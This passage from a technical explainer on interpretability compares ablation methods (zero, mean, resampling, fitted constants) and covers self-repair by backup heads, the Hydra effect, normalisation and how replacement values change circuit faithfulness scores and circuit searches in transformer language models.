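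Consider a feature that has a strength of 5 on 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Zero ablation changes only the tokens where the feature is active. Mean ablation sets the feature to its mean strength of 0.1 on every token, a value it never normally has. Resampling its strength from all tokens removes the feature from 98% of the tokens where it was active and adds it to 2% of the others. Each change affects 1.96% of all tokens, so resampling inserts the feature as often as it deletes it.

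To avoid these insertions, the experimenter can resample only where the feature is active, and only from its nonzero values. But this doesn't delete the feature either, because the information about where it is active remains, so the experiment tests only whether the feature's exact strength matters.

#### When sparse features cancel one another

Zero is a poor ablation value for features that work as a group. Some transformers produce *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. In the middle of GPT-2, they cause a single direction to account for 97% of the variance in the residual stream. Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders often build this direction from several features whose other parts cancel. Setting one of those features to zero would disrupt the cancellation.

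For example, the directions (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, −0.98), each with a strength of 250, sum to (100, 0). Zeroing the first leaves (50, −245), whose second coordinate is large where the original was zero. The damage comes mainly from the zero contradicting the remaining feature. Zeroing both features would leave (0, 0), without this error. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan took the 50 features with the largest effects and removed only the part of each perpendicular to the dominant direction. This reproduced 97.5% of the total effect.

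They then checked whether the 50 features whose ablation most raised the model's loss would reappear in autoencoders trained from different random starting points. A feature counts as shared if any feature in the other autoencoder, even one outside its top 50, points in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The score is the percentage of the 50 features that are shared, averaged over several comparisons.

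| Ablation used for the ranking | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Mean | 4.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| Resample from all tokens | 4.0% | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| Resample only active values | 83.0% | 27.5% | 92.5% |
| Resample active values from similar positions | 87.0% | 42.5% | 92.5% |
| *All features, without ranking* | 46.6% | 62.9% | 58.1% |

Delisle and Tan tested resampling on only some of the features in the two larger models. The choice of rule hardly matters in Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for 70% of the variance, but in GPT-2 it completely changes which features appear important. Replacing one active value with another probably preserves most of the cancellation, especially if both come from similar positions in the text. When they removed the dominant direction before training, the three resampling scores for GPT-2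 rose to 77.5%, 85.0% and 89.0%.

A high score shows that a ranking selects features that other autoencoders also find, but those features may still have little effect on the model. Delisle and Tan checked this with a simpler correction, in which they kept the original autoencoders and excluded from the ranking any feature partly aligned with the dominant direction. The score for GPT-2 under zero ablation rose from 5.5% to 77.5%, while the average effect of a top-50 feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats.

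They then tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" by choosing five of the top 50 features and copying their strengths from a sentence whose subject differed in grammatical number. An attempt succeeded only if the model also kept its verb when only another noun had changed. This worked in 9.0% of cases in GPT-2 and 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B with the corrected ranking, but never in either model with the original ranking.

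## How far each replacement pushes, and how later layers respond

A replacement activation, whether zero, an average or taken from another prompt, may fall inside or far outside the range that a neuron or attention head normally produces. Ahmad and colleagues compare all these replacements by measuring how far each one moves a component from its value on one prompt towards its value on another.

### The dose of a replacement value

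The scale requires two prompts with different answers, x and x′, and a component whose output is a single number, such as a neuron. Let a(x) and a(x′) be its activations, m their midpoint, and D = a(x′) − a(x) the contrast between them. Writing the value v into a run on x then has the *dose*

dose = 2(m − v) / D

The dose is +1 for the clean activation, 0 for the midpoint, and −1 for the activation from x′. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two prompts. A negative dose is evidence for the answer to x′, and a dose below −1 is stronger evidence for that answer than x′ provides. A dose above +1 exaggerates the evidence for the original answer.

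Suppose a model judges whether statements are true, and one neuron outputs 3 on "Paris is in France" and 1 on "Paris is in Italy". The midpoint is 2. The contrast is −2 when the model runs on the true statement and +2 when it runs on the false one. The losses in the table are computed from the doses, assuming that the right answer's lead is 4.6 times the dose, as in the softened two-input classifier.

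| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Mean, 2.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.74 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 | 4.5 |
| Value from the other statement | −1 | −1 | 4.5 |

On the true statement, zero ablation pushes the activation well past its value for a false statement and raises the loss by about 9 nats. On the false statement, it strengthens the original answer and barely changes the loss. Any constant replacement has opposite doses on the two prompts of a pair, so the average logit difference is 0 whether the constant is the midpoint, the mean or zero.

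If 60% of the statements in the reference set are true, the mean is 2.2 rather than 2. In general, if a share q of the reference set has the same answer as the current prompt, the average dose of mean ablation is 2q − 1, which is 0 when the set is balanced.

### The doses of common ablations

Ahmad and colleagues applied the scale to the neurons that carry the true-or-false verdict in versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zero ablation has a dose of 2m/D, which is neutral only if the midpoint m is zero. They found that it rarely is for neurons specialised for the task. The dose also varies from pair to pair, because m and D do.

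Mean ablation was close to neutral on average, as it was for heads 9.6 and 9.9 on IOI, but its dose on individual pairs reached a magnitude of 5.1. Such extremes come from dividing by a small contrast. If the neuron outputs 2.1 on one statement and 1.9 on its partner, replacing the 2.1 with a mean of 2.2 gives a dose of +2 but moves the activation by only 0.1. A dose can therefore be large relative to the difference between the two prompts' activations and still have little effect on the output.

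A random draw from a balanced set of true and false statements has a dose near +1 if the drawn statement has the same answer as the original and near −1 if it has the opposite answer. If the doses were exactly +1 and −1 and equally common, their variance would be 1. The measured variance was 1.35 to 2.48, depending on the neuron. If the draws come from ordinary text, the dose depends on the neuron's average activation in such text. When that average is close to zero, resampling amounts to zero ablation with added noise.

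The scale works best for tasks with two answers. With more than two, later components may respond to the same replacement along different axes, so the dose would differ between components. On IOI, the activation from an ABC prompt need not lie on the line between the activations for John and Mary.

### Self-repair: when later components offset an ablation

The dose describes what the experimenter writes into the model, but the result also depends on how later components respond. *Self-repair* occurs when changes in later components' outputs oppose the replacement's direct effect.

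Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads. A head's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the right token's logit when everything else stays fixed. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

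#### Backup heads on IOI

Wang and colleagues discovered the effect on IOI. When they ablated the three *name mover* heads (including 9.9), which copy the receiver's name to the output, other heads in GPT-2 small took over part of the copying. They called these other heads *backup name movers*.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how backup heads compensate for ablated name movers, using the paper's own IOI prompts. Zeroing all three name movers lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their ordinary outputs after the ablation, the lead dropped by a further 0.57, so the rise in the backup heads' output was partly responsible for preserving the answer.

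#### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had caused GPT-2 small to develop backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

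*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* reports that, in most layers, an ablation did less harm than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would cause. The researchers had expected at least as much harm, because an ablation might also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its support for the favoured answer when they ablated an earlier one. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

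Late MLP blocks also responded. In ordinary runs they lowered the logit of the token the model favoured, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported this token was ablated. In the middle of the network, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers accounted for more of the response to early ablations, while MLP blocks accounted for nearly all of it by layer 23 of 32.

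#### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair requires no response from any head or neuron, only the rescaling that follows when an ablation shortens the residual stream. If S is the scale the model divides by in the ordinary run and S′ the scale after ablation, Rushing and Nanda show that, for a last-layer head with no later component to respond,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

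Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A shrinkage of 2% offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect because the rescaling applies to the whole logit.

They confirmed this in Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. On the 2% of tokens where one such head had its largest direct effect, they replaced the head's output and measured the residual stream. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens with random draws, 99% with means and all of them with zeros. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token.

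Across models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, with each percentage capped between 0 and 100. The paper presents this figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere describes it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. To limit this compensation, the paper suggests avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale at its original value during the ablated run.

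#### Neurons and heads that write against the answer

Rushing and Nanda also traced the opposition in late MLP blocks to individual neurons. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In one Pythia-160M experiment, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually lowered the right token's logit in the ordinary run and lowered it less after the ablation.

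A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. When one head of Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated most differed from prompt to prompt. For the Pythia head, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

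Attention heads can behave in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For "All's fair in love and", it helps prevent the model from predicting "love" again. On IOI, the head lowers the logit of the receiver's name because the name movers predict it, so the head has less to suppress once the experimenter ablates the name movers.

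McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on IOI to the suppressing head 10.7 and the similar head 11.10. When the name movers copy a name, suppressing heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the suppression and strengthens the backup copying, and both changes increase the correct name's lead.

### Opposition that exists before the ablation

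Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is a fixed reaction to the upstream signal, which operates in every ordinary run and becomes visible when an experimenter changes that signal. A single ablation can't distinguish this from an emergency response to damage, because a unit that switches on after a loss and a unit that always responds in proportion to the signal can produce the same output. They therefore shifted the verdict neurons by several different amounts.

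At each dose they measured a later unit's contribution by swapping in that unit's activation from the partner statement, with the verdict neurons there at the matching dose, and recording how far the right answer's lead fell. They fitted the results with

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A unit with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, which supports the answer less, or opposes it more, as the upstream signal for that answer grows. A unit with a positive slope is a *relay*. One Mistral neuron has a baseline of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the right answer's lead by 0.79 in an ordinary run, by 0.39 at the midpoint, and by almost nothing when the verdict neurons are given their values from the partner statement. An experimenter who saw only the last two runs might conclude that the neuron had begun to help the model answer correctly.

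#### How strong the evidence for a straight line is

Of 81 later units that the verdict neurons could influence in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. These slopes show that the units' contributions change with the dose, but not that the change is linear. Ahmad and colleagues left doses of +½ and −½ out of the fit, and the lines predicted the results at those doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, which is better evidence of linearity.

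A slightly curved line predicted them even better. The test supports a smooth, nearly linear response between −1 and +1, and most responses level off beyond −1. All the units came from a list chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and the task was a single one-word verdict, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different for other units or tasks.

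Ahmad and colleagues tested the rule on the IOI circuit, which other researchers had mapped, by varying the dose of heads 9.6 and 9.9 over 300 pairs of prompts. Seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 followed the rule (head 10.7, five backup heads and the name mover 10.0), all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. Of the other three heads, two had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response, which became straight when the experimenters moved head 10.7 along with the name movers.

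The count of seven depends on how the analysis is done. Two of these heads fail if the fit excludes the ordinary run, and all ten pass if the measurements use a different reference. The negative direction of the response seems more secure than the count.

"Opposition" also fits some of these heads better than others. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads together already added 0.57 to the correct name's lead before any ablation, so as a group they did not write against it. The name movers were already restraining the backup heads at that point, which agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding about attention. Gong and colleagues also saw the backup heads' output rise gradually as they removed more of the three name movers, which suggests a graded response rather than a single switch.

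Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out true switching in other cases. A component that contributes nothing in ordinary runs, doesn't respond to small changes, and activates only after a large loss would contradict their account.

#### Why self-repair looks noisy

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes later layers compensated by more than the head had contributed, so ablating it improved the prediction. They doubted that one mechanism could explain all this. Ahmad and colleagues propose that much of the variation comes from uncontrolled differences in how far each replacement pushes the model.

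Suppose the neuron in the Paris example adds its dose to the right answer's lead, and a later unit subtracts 0.7 times the dose. In an ordinary run the dose is 1, so the later unit contributes −0.7. Writing in the midpoint makes the dose 0, which raises the later unit's contribution by 0.7, to zero. Zero ablation on the true statement makes the dose −2, so the contribution rises by 2.1, to +1.4. On the false statement, zero ablation makes the dose +2, and the contribution falls by 0.7, to −1.4. The same fixed coefficient would therefore look like self-repair of two different sizes on the true statement and like the opposite of self-repair on the false one.

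This is a plausible source of noise, but it is untested for most of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured, because they used ordinary text, which has no partner prompts for calculating a dose. The fitted lines also come from runs that moved the verdict neurons in opposite directions on the two statements of a pair. Zero and mean ablation give both statements the same value, so applying the lines to these ablations relies on the linear model.

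Normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in this experiment for the units that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is consistent with the larger figure for ablated heads, because swapping a neuron towards its opposite value need not shorten the residual stream, and at high doses the swap often lengthened it.

### What a small measured effect can mean

Ablating an early component lowers the right answer's lead by 0.3 in each of two simple arrangements, even though the component does a different job in each. In both, the component adds 1 to the lead. A later unit either subtracts 0.7 whenever it receives the component's signal, or adds 0.7 only when that signal is missing. McGrath and colleagues used a similar pair of toy models.

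| Quantity | Constant opposition | Silent backup |
|---|---|---|
| Later unit's contribution, ordinary run | −0.7 | 0 |
| Lead, ordinary run | 0.3 | 1 |
| Later unit's contribution, early component ablated | 0 | 0.7 |
| Lead, early component ablated | 0 | 0.7 |
| Drop in the lead | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With constant opposition, nothing has replaced the early component. Ablation correctly measures its net contribution to the ordinary lead as 0.3. The direct effect of 1 is misleading because it leaves out the opposition that the component causes. If Ahmad and colleagues' account holds widely, many small ablation effects reflect small net contributions.

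If the later unit is a silent backup, the answer in the unablated model comes entirely from the early component, so an effect of 0.3 understates what that component does there. It is still the right measure for Li and Janson's question about performance without the component. To explain the unablated run, a researcher also needs the direct effect and a measurement of what the later unit does before the ablation.

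Self-repair is usually incomplete, which limits how much it distorts circuit searches. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components tend to be much more important than the rest, so they are often easy to find even when the proportional error is large. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be misjudged, especially if the amount of repair differs between them.

### Finding backups by ablating the main components first

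Ablating components one at a time in an intact model can miss the backups. In the last arrangement, zeroing the silent unit alone changes nothing, exactly as if it were irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much a candidate's effect grows once the main components are gone:

1. Ablate the candidate alone and measure the change in the model's logits.
2. Ablate the main components, such as the three name movers, and save the new logits.
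3. Ablate the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

The size of a change in the output is measured by the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. For small changes, this variance is about twice the KL divergence.

The subtraction distinguishes the two arrangements in the table by sign. The silent backup's score is positive because ablating it has no effect while the early component is intact, but an effect of 0.7 once that component is removed. Ablating the opposing unit changes the lead by 0.7 before the removal and by nothing afterwards, so its score is negative.

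On IOI, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight known backup heads placed. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Replacement value | Candidate ablated alone | Growth after ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
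| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Activation from a random prompt and position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian noise with matching mean and variance | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The choice of replacement changes the result by 0.15 when ablating candidates alone, but by only 0.03 when measuring growth. The stochastic methods used the same random value in both steps, so differences between draws couldn't be mistaken for growth.

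Disturbing the model more does not by itself explain the gain. When Gong and colleagues zeroed 16 other groups of three heads that did similar damage to the answer, the score fell to about 0.40. Measuring candidates' effects after the ablation, without subtracting their original effects, gave 0.758. Holding the normalisation scale fixed raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983, so the method was not just detecting a smaller residual stream norm.

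Even so, only four of the eight known backup heads were among the top eight in the ranking. Looking for heads whose activity correlates with that of the name movers did nearly as well, at 0.93, without any ablation. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution, which resembles how Wang and colleagues first identified the backups, scored slightly higher, at 0.971. But the top eight in that ranking repeatedly included head 10.7. This head suppresses the correct name less after the ablation, but it doesn't take over any copying.

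The evidence beyond these backup heads is weaker. In 12 further tests covering four groups of heads, Gong and colleagues compared the growth ranking with a separate ranking by how much each head repaired the behaviour. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 tests, but their average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the experimenter to know the main components before looking for their backups.

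## Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit

Researchers use a *keep-only test* to check whether a proposed circuit can do the task without the rest of the model. They leave the circuit's components running and replace the outputs of everything else. Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit this way. They kept 26 attention heads, each only at the token positions where it has a role in the circuit, and replaced all other head outputs with averages over ABC prompts. The MLP blocks ran as usual.

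The kept heads don't keep their original activations. Each one computes its output from a residual stream that now contains the averages, so a replacement in layer 2 can change what a kept head does in layer 9. At the end, the experimenter compares the right name's lead with its lead in the full model:

share recovered = average lead of the circuit / average lead of the full model

This is one measure of *faithfulness*, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the full model when everything outside it is ablated. The IOI circuit scored 87%.

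### Keeping a circuit and ablating it

Ablating the circuit itself, with the rest of the model intact, tests whether the model needs the circuit. The result can disagree with that of the keep-only test, which ablates everything outside the circuit. If a model has two circuits that can each do the task, ablating one may change nothing, although each would pass the keep-only test. If a proposed circuit lacks one essential head, ablating the circuit still breaks the answer, but the circuit fails the keep-only test.

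Miller and colleagues list four tests, which differ in the prompt and in the part of the model that receives activations from the other prompt:

| Prompt | What the experimenter copies in | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | counterfactual activations, into the circuit | the model loses the answer |
| Clean | counterfactual activations, into everything else | the model keeps the answer |
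| Counterfactual | clean activations, into the circuit | the model recovers the answer |
| Counterfactual | clean activations, into everything else | the model doesn't recover the answer |

Copying clean activations into the circuit is an easier test of sufficiency than running a clean prompt with everything outside the circuit ablated, because the saved activations already include the effects of earlier components. For example, an IOI circuit that contains the name movers but omits the S-Inhibition heads could pass the easier test. The harder test would reveal the omission, because the name movers would have to compute their outputs without the S-Inhibition heads steering their attention.

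### How many small effects add up

The IOI circuit leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Suppose replacing any one of them shifts the right name's lead by about 0.1. This is under 3% of the ordinary lead of 3.56, so an experimenter who ablated heads one at a time would probably ignore it. If later components don't respond to the replacements, the shifts add up to a total whose size is typically about 0.1 × √118, or 1.1, if their signs are random, and about 11.8 if they all have the same sign.

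The replacement values affect how much these shifts point in the same direction. Replacing activations with zeros removes every head's fixed offset at once. Activations from a single other prompt can all support the same wrong answer. Averages over many prompts don't all support the same answer, but later layers may respond to them differently than they would to any real activation.

Missing information also accumulates. When an experimenter ablates one head, other components may still hold copies of the information it carried, but a keep-only test removes every copy outside the circuit. This is intentional, because a circuit that depends on those copies is incomplete. However, a low score can come from either missing information or many small false signals.

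Replacing a large part of a model doesn't always do much damage. Li and Janson chose a layer in GPT-2 XL and replaced the outputs of all later attention layers at the last token with fitted constants. When the chosen layer was about layer 35 of 48 or later, this raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats. By that depth, the last token's residual stream evidently held nearly everything the model needed from the other tokens.

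### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues checked how much the IOI circuit's 87% depended on the details of the test. They varied the test and kept the circuit the same:

| Change to the test | Effect on the share recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole head outputs | much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use one ABC prompt's activations instead of an average | lower |
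| Ablate outside heads or connections without regard to token position | lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

The drop with single ABC prompts was statistically clear when they ablated heads but not when they ablated connections. They call ablation with single ABC prompts resample ablation, though each ABC prompt shares the clean prompt's template. Scores were also higher on prompts that name the giver first, like the running example, than on prompts that name the receiver first.

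The first change is the most troubling, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections. Their test kept 26 heads and every connection between them, including some that the circuit doesn't contain. Also ablating these extra connections raised the lead above that of the full model, so some of them must have been reducing it. One plausible example is a connection that carries the predicted name to head 10.7, which suppresses that name.

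A score above 100% therefore also counts against a circuit as an account of the full model. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as its authors specify it, which means testing individual connections if they list connections and particular token positions if they name positions.

#### Averages that hide individual prompts

The order of averaging matters because percentages can be very large on prompts where the full model's lead for the right name is small. Suppose the full model's lead is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's leads are 4.5 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 5.5/6.5, or 85%. Averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives little weight to prompts where the full model's lead is small.

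Even with the original method of ablation, few prompts matched the average. Some scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit's scores should vary little across prompts, since otherwise prompts where it overshoots may offset prompts where it fails.

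### A circuit that scores below chance

Other researchers had found a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit and counted how often the right sport had the highest logit of the three. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, both for the fully ablated model and for the circuit.

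A circuit that had only lost information would still be right about a third of the time. A score of zero shows that the replaced parts supplied a definite wrong answer, which the circuit couldn't outweigh. This doesn't refute the original claim, which was about where the model recalls the sport, not everything it needs to answer. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both kinds of replacement, which supports that claim.

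A third circuit, in a small four-layer, attention-only model, predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections outside it, this circuit also scored significantly higher if they substituted average activations rather than activations from other prompts. Its score dropped when they kept it only at the token positions that its discoverers had named, so the circuit must also operate at other positions.

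#### What counts as zero

A percentage also depends on the score that counts as 0%. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues set 0% at the lead of the *empty circuit*, which is the model with everything ablated. That lead depends on the replacement values. Suppose the full model's lead is 3.5 and a circuit's is 1.75. If the replacement values favour neither name, the empty circuit has a lead of 0 and the circuit scores 50%. If they come from prompts in which the two people swap roles, the empty circuit behaves as the model does on those prompts and has a lead of −3.5. The circuit's lead is then 5.25 above the empty circuit's, and the full model's is 7 above it, so the circuit scores 75%.

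The higher score is reasonable, since the circuit produced the same lead despite evidence for the other name. But scores from different kinds of ablation are hard to compare unless researchers also report the leads of the full and empty models.

### Searching for circuits with different replacement values

The replacement values also affect which circuits a search finds. Li and Janson ran separate searches on GPT-2 small with four kinds of ablation. Their method gives every connection a weight between 0 and 1 that mixes its ordinary value with its replacement. It then uses gradient descent to lower the loss while penalising the number of connections it keeps. With counterfactual ablation, it found an IOI circuit with 385 connections and a loss of 0.220 nats. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss had about twice as many connections.

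At 1,000 connections, about 3% of the total, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a much lower loss than the best circuits under the other methods:

| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | How much lower the loss is with optimal ablation | Loss relative to optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 32% | 1.5 times |
| Mean | 62% | 2.6 times |
| Resample | 88% | 8.3 times |

The differences were even larger for smaller circuits. Two of the three comparisons had to come out this way if the search and the fitting worked well, because no total ablation can do better than the best constants. The 32% result is more informative because counterfactual ablation is only partial, so that result was not guaranteed.

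#### The argument from hand-built circuits

Li and Janson also compared the circuits from their search with those that researchers had worked out by hand for IOI and the greater-than task. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-built circuit on IOI and 42% lower on greater-than. With the other kinds of ablation, the search found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built ones and losses that were 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on greater-than.

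The larger gaps may arise because the hand-built circuits are poor, or because the loss mostly reflects false signals from the ablated parts. Li and Janson prefer the second explanation, because the people who built these circuits had studied what each part does and so probably included the important ones. A search that minimises the loss under mean ablation can keep a connection that contributes little to the task because replacing it would do harm, or ablate a group of connections whose false signals happen to cancel. People who build circuits by hand don't select for these effects. With well-chosen constants there is less false signal to avoid, so the search has less of an advantage.

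The force of this argument depends on how complete the hand-built circuits are, and later work casts doubt on that.

 

Fitted constants might also narrow the gap by acting as trained biases that compensate for parts the hand-built circuits really lack. They couldn't make random sets of connections perform well, but a nearly complete circuit would need much less compensation.

#### Searching with one replacement and testing with another

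Mueller and colleagues compared replacement values using the same search method, edge attribution patching, throughout. This method estimates the effect of replacing each connection without running the ablation, by multiplying the difference between the replacement and the ordinary activation by the gradient of the output measure. They searched with counterfactual, mean and fitted values, then tested every circuit with counterfactual ablation. The first three rows of the table give the average distance between the circuits' faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better.

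| Model and task | Counterfactual | Mean | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| *Model with a known circuit (higher is better)* | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual values did best in all three comparisons on ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the test also used counterfactual values. The last row, which avoids this advantage, comes from a model they trained to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified. It gives the probability that the method ranks a connection in this circuit above one outside it. On this measure, averages and fitted constants did slightly better than counterfactual values.

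This result comes from only one model, and a more accurate gradient method with counterfactual values scored 0.81 on that model. But the result suggests that much of the large gap on GPT-2 small comes from matching the search to the test. The benchmark is not a conclusive test of how well optimal ablation works in a search, because Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants once, while Li and Janson fit them together with the circuit.

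#### Smaller circuits with zeros

The replacement also affects how small a circuit can be. Gao and colleagues extracted circuits from their weight-sparse transformers by replacing everything outside each circuit with averages over the training data. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) replicated their main results but found that zeros usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. The post also presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't follow the full model's computation.

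A smaller circuit is easier to read, but its smaller size isn't evidence that zero ablation deletes information more cleanly. Zero ablation might also make the task easier by removing components that worked against the answer.

### Removal results agree where keep-only results don't

Oskin measured this effect in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The 46,080 components were the outputs of individual MLP neurons and individual attention-head channels. For each prediction, Oskin added up the components' signed contributions to the predicted token's logit, starting with the largest, until the sum reached 90% of the net total. This took a few dozen components. Oskin then ablated either these components or all the others, using three kinds of replacement.

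| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the circuit changes the prediction | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keeping only the circuit preserves the prediction | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The removal results agree within seven percentage points. Removing a few large contributions takes away much of the support for the prediction, whatever values replace them. In the keep-only test, the replacement values supply nearly all of the model's activity, and survival differs by a factor of eleven between zero and resample ablation.

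Oskin argues that zeroing everything outside the circuit makes the circuit look better than it is. In this model, the negative contributions to the predicted token's logit add up to about 20 times the net support for it, and they come from a very large number of components. Zeroing removes these negative contributions, so the logit can end up higher than in the full model. It also removes support for competing tokens. In a related test that zeroed every component at the position of the prediction, leaving only the token's embedding, the model still made the same prediction 12% of the time, so those predictions can't be attributed to a circuit.

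#### Small sets that do suffice

The few dozen components were therefore usually necessary but not sufficient. Oskin then searched directly for sets of components that preserve a prediction when zeros replace everything else at its position. The search succeeded for 115 predictions that needed at least one component, with a median of eight components. Eight random components never preserved the prediction, and the eight with the largest contributions did so in 7% of cases.

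To check that these small sets didn't depend on zeros, Oskin tried a more natural background. A fixed linear map can predict about three quarters of what each layer adds to the residual stream from the stream that layer receives. When the map's output replaced the zeros, a simpler search needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 for zeros. Small sufficient sets therefore exist for at least two quite different backgrounds.

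These sets aren't unique, though. Oskin repeated the search from random starting points. When both searches succeeded, the two sets shared at least half their members in about half the cases, but shared none in a fifth. A circuit that passes a keep-only test may be one of several that would pass, and the test doesn't show which of them the full model relies on. The search also uses the known answer at every step, so it shows that such sets exist but doesn't predict which components they will contain.

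Oskin suggests checking any keep-only result by testing whether keeping more components helps. In this model, raising the number from zero to 2,048 increased the share of surviving predictions by 63 percentage points, though not steadily. In another series of circuits, survival peaked at 434 components and fell at 720, even though the larger circuit contained the smaller one. Extra components can hurt if their outputs work against the answer or if they respond badly to the replacement values around them.

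#### What removal leaves open

Removal results were also consistent between zero and mean ablation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which tested circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the search method.

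Despite this robustness, removal is not a substitute for the keep-only test. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Such components may be necessary for almost anything the model does, so the damage from removing them is weak evidence about a particular task.

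Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP blocks. A keep-only test could in principle reveal that a circuit of widely shared components lacks something specific to the task, but only if the replacement values don't cause the failure themselves.

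### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

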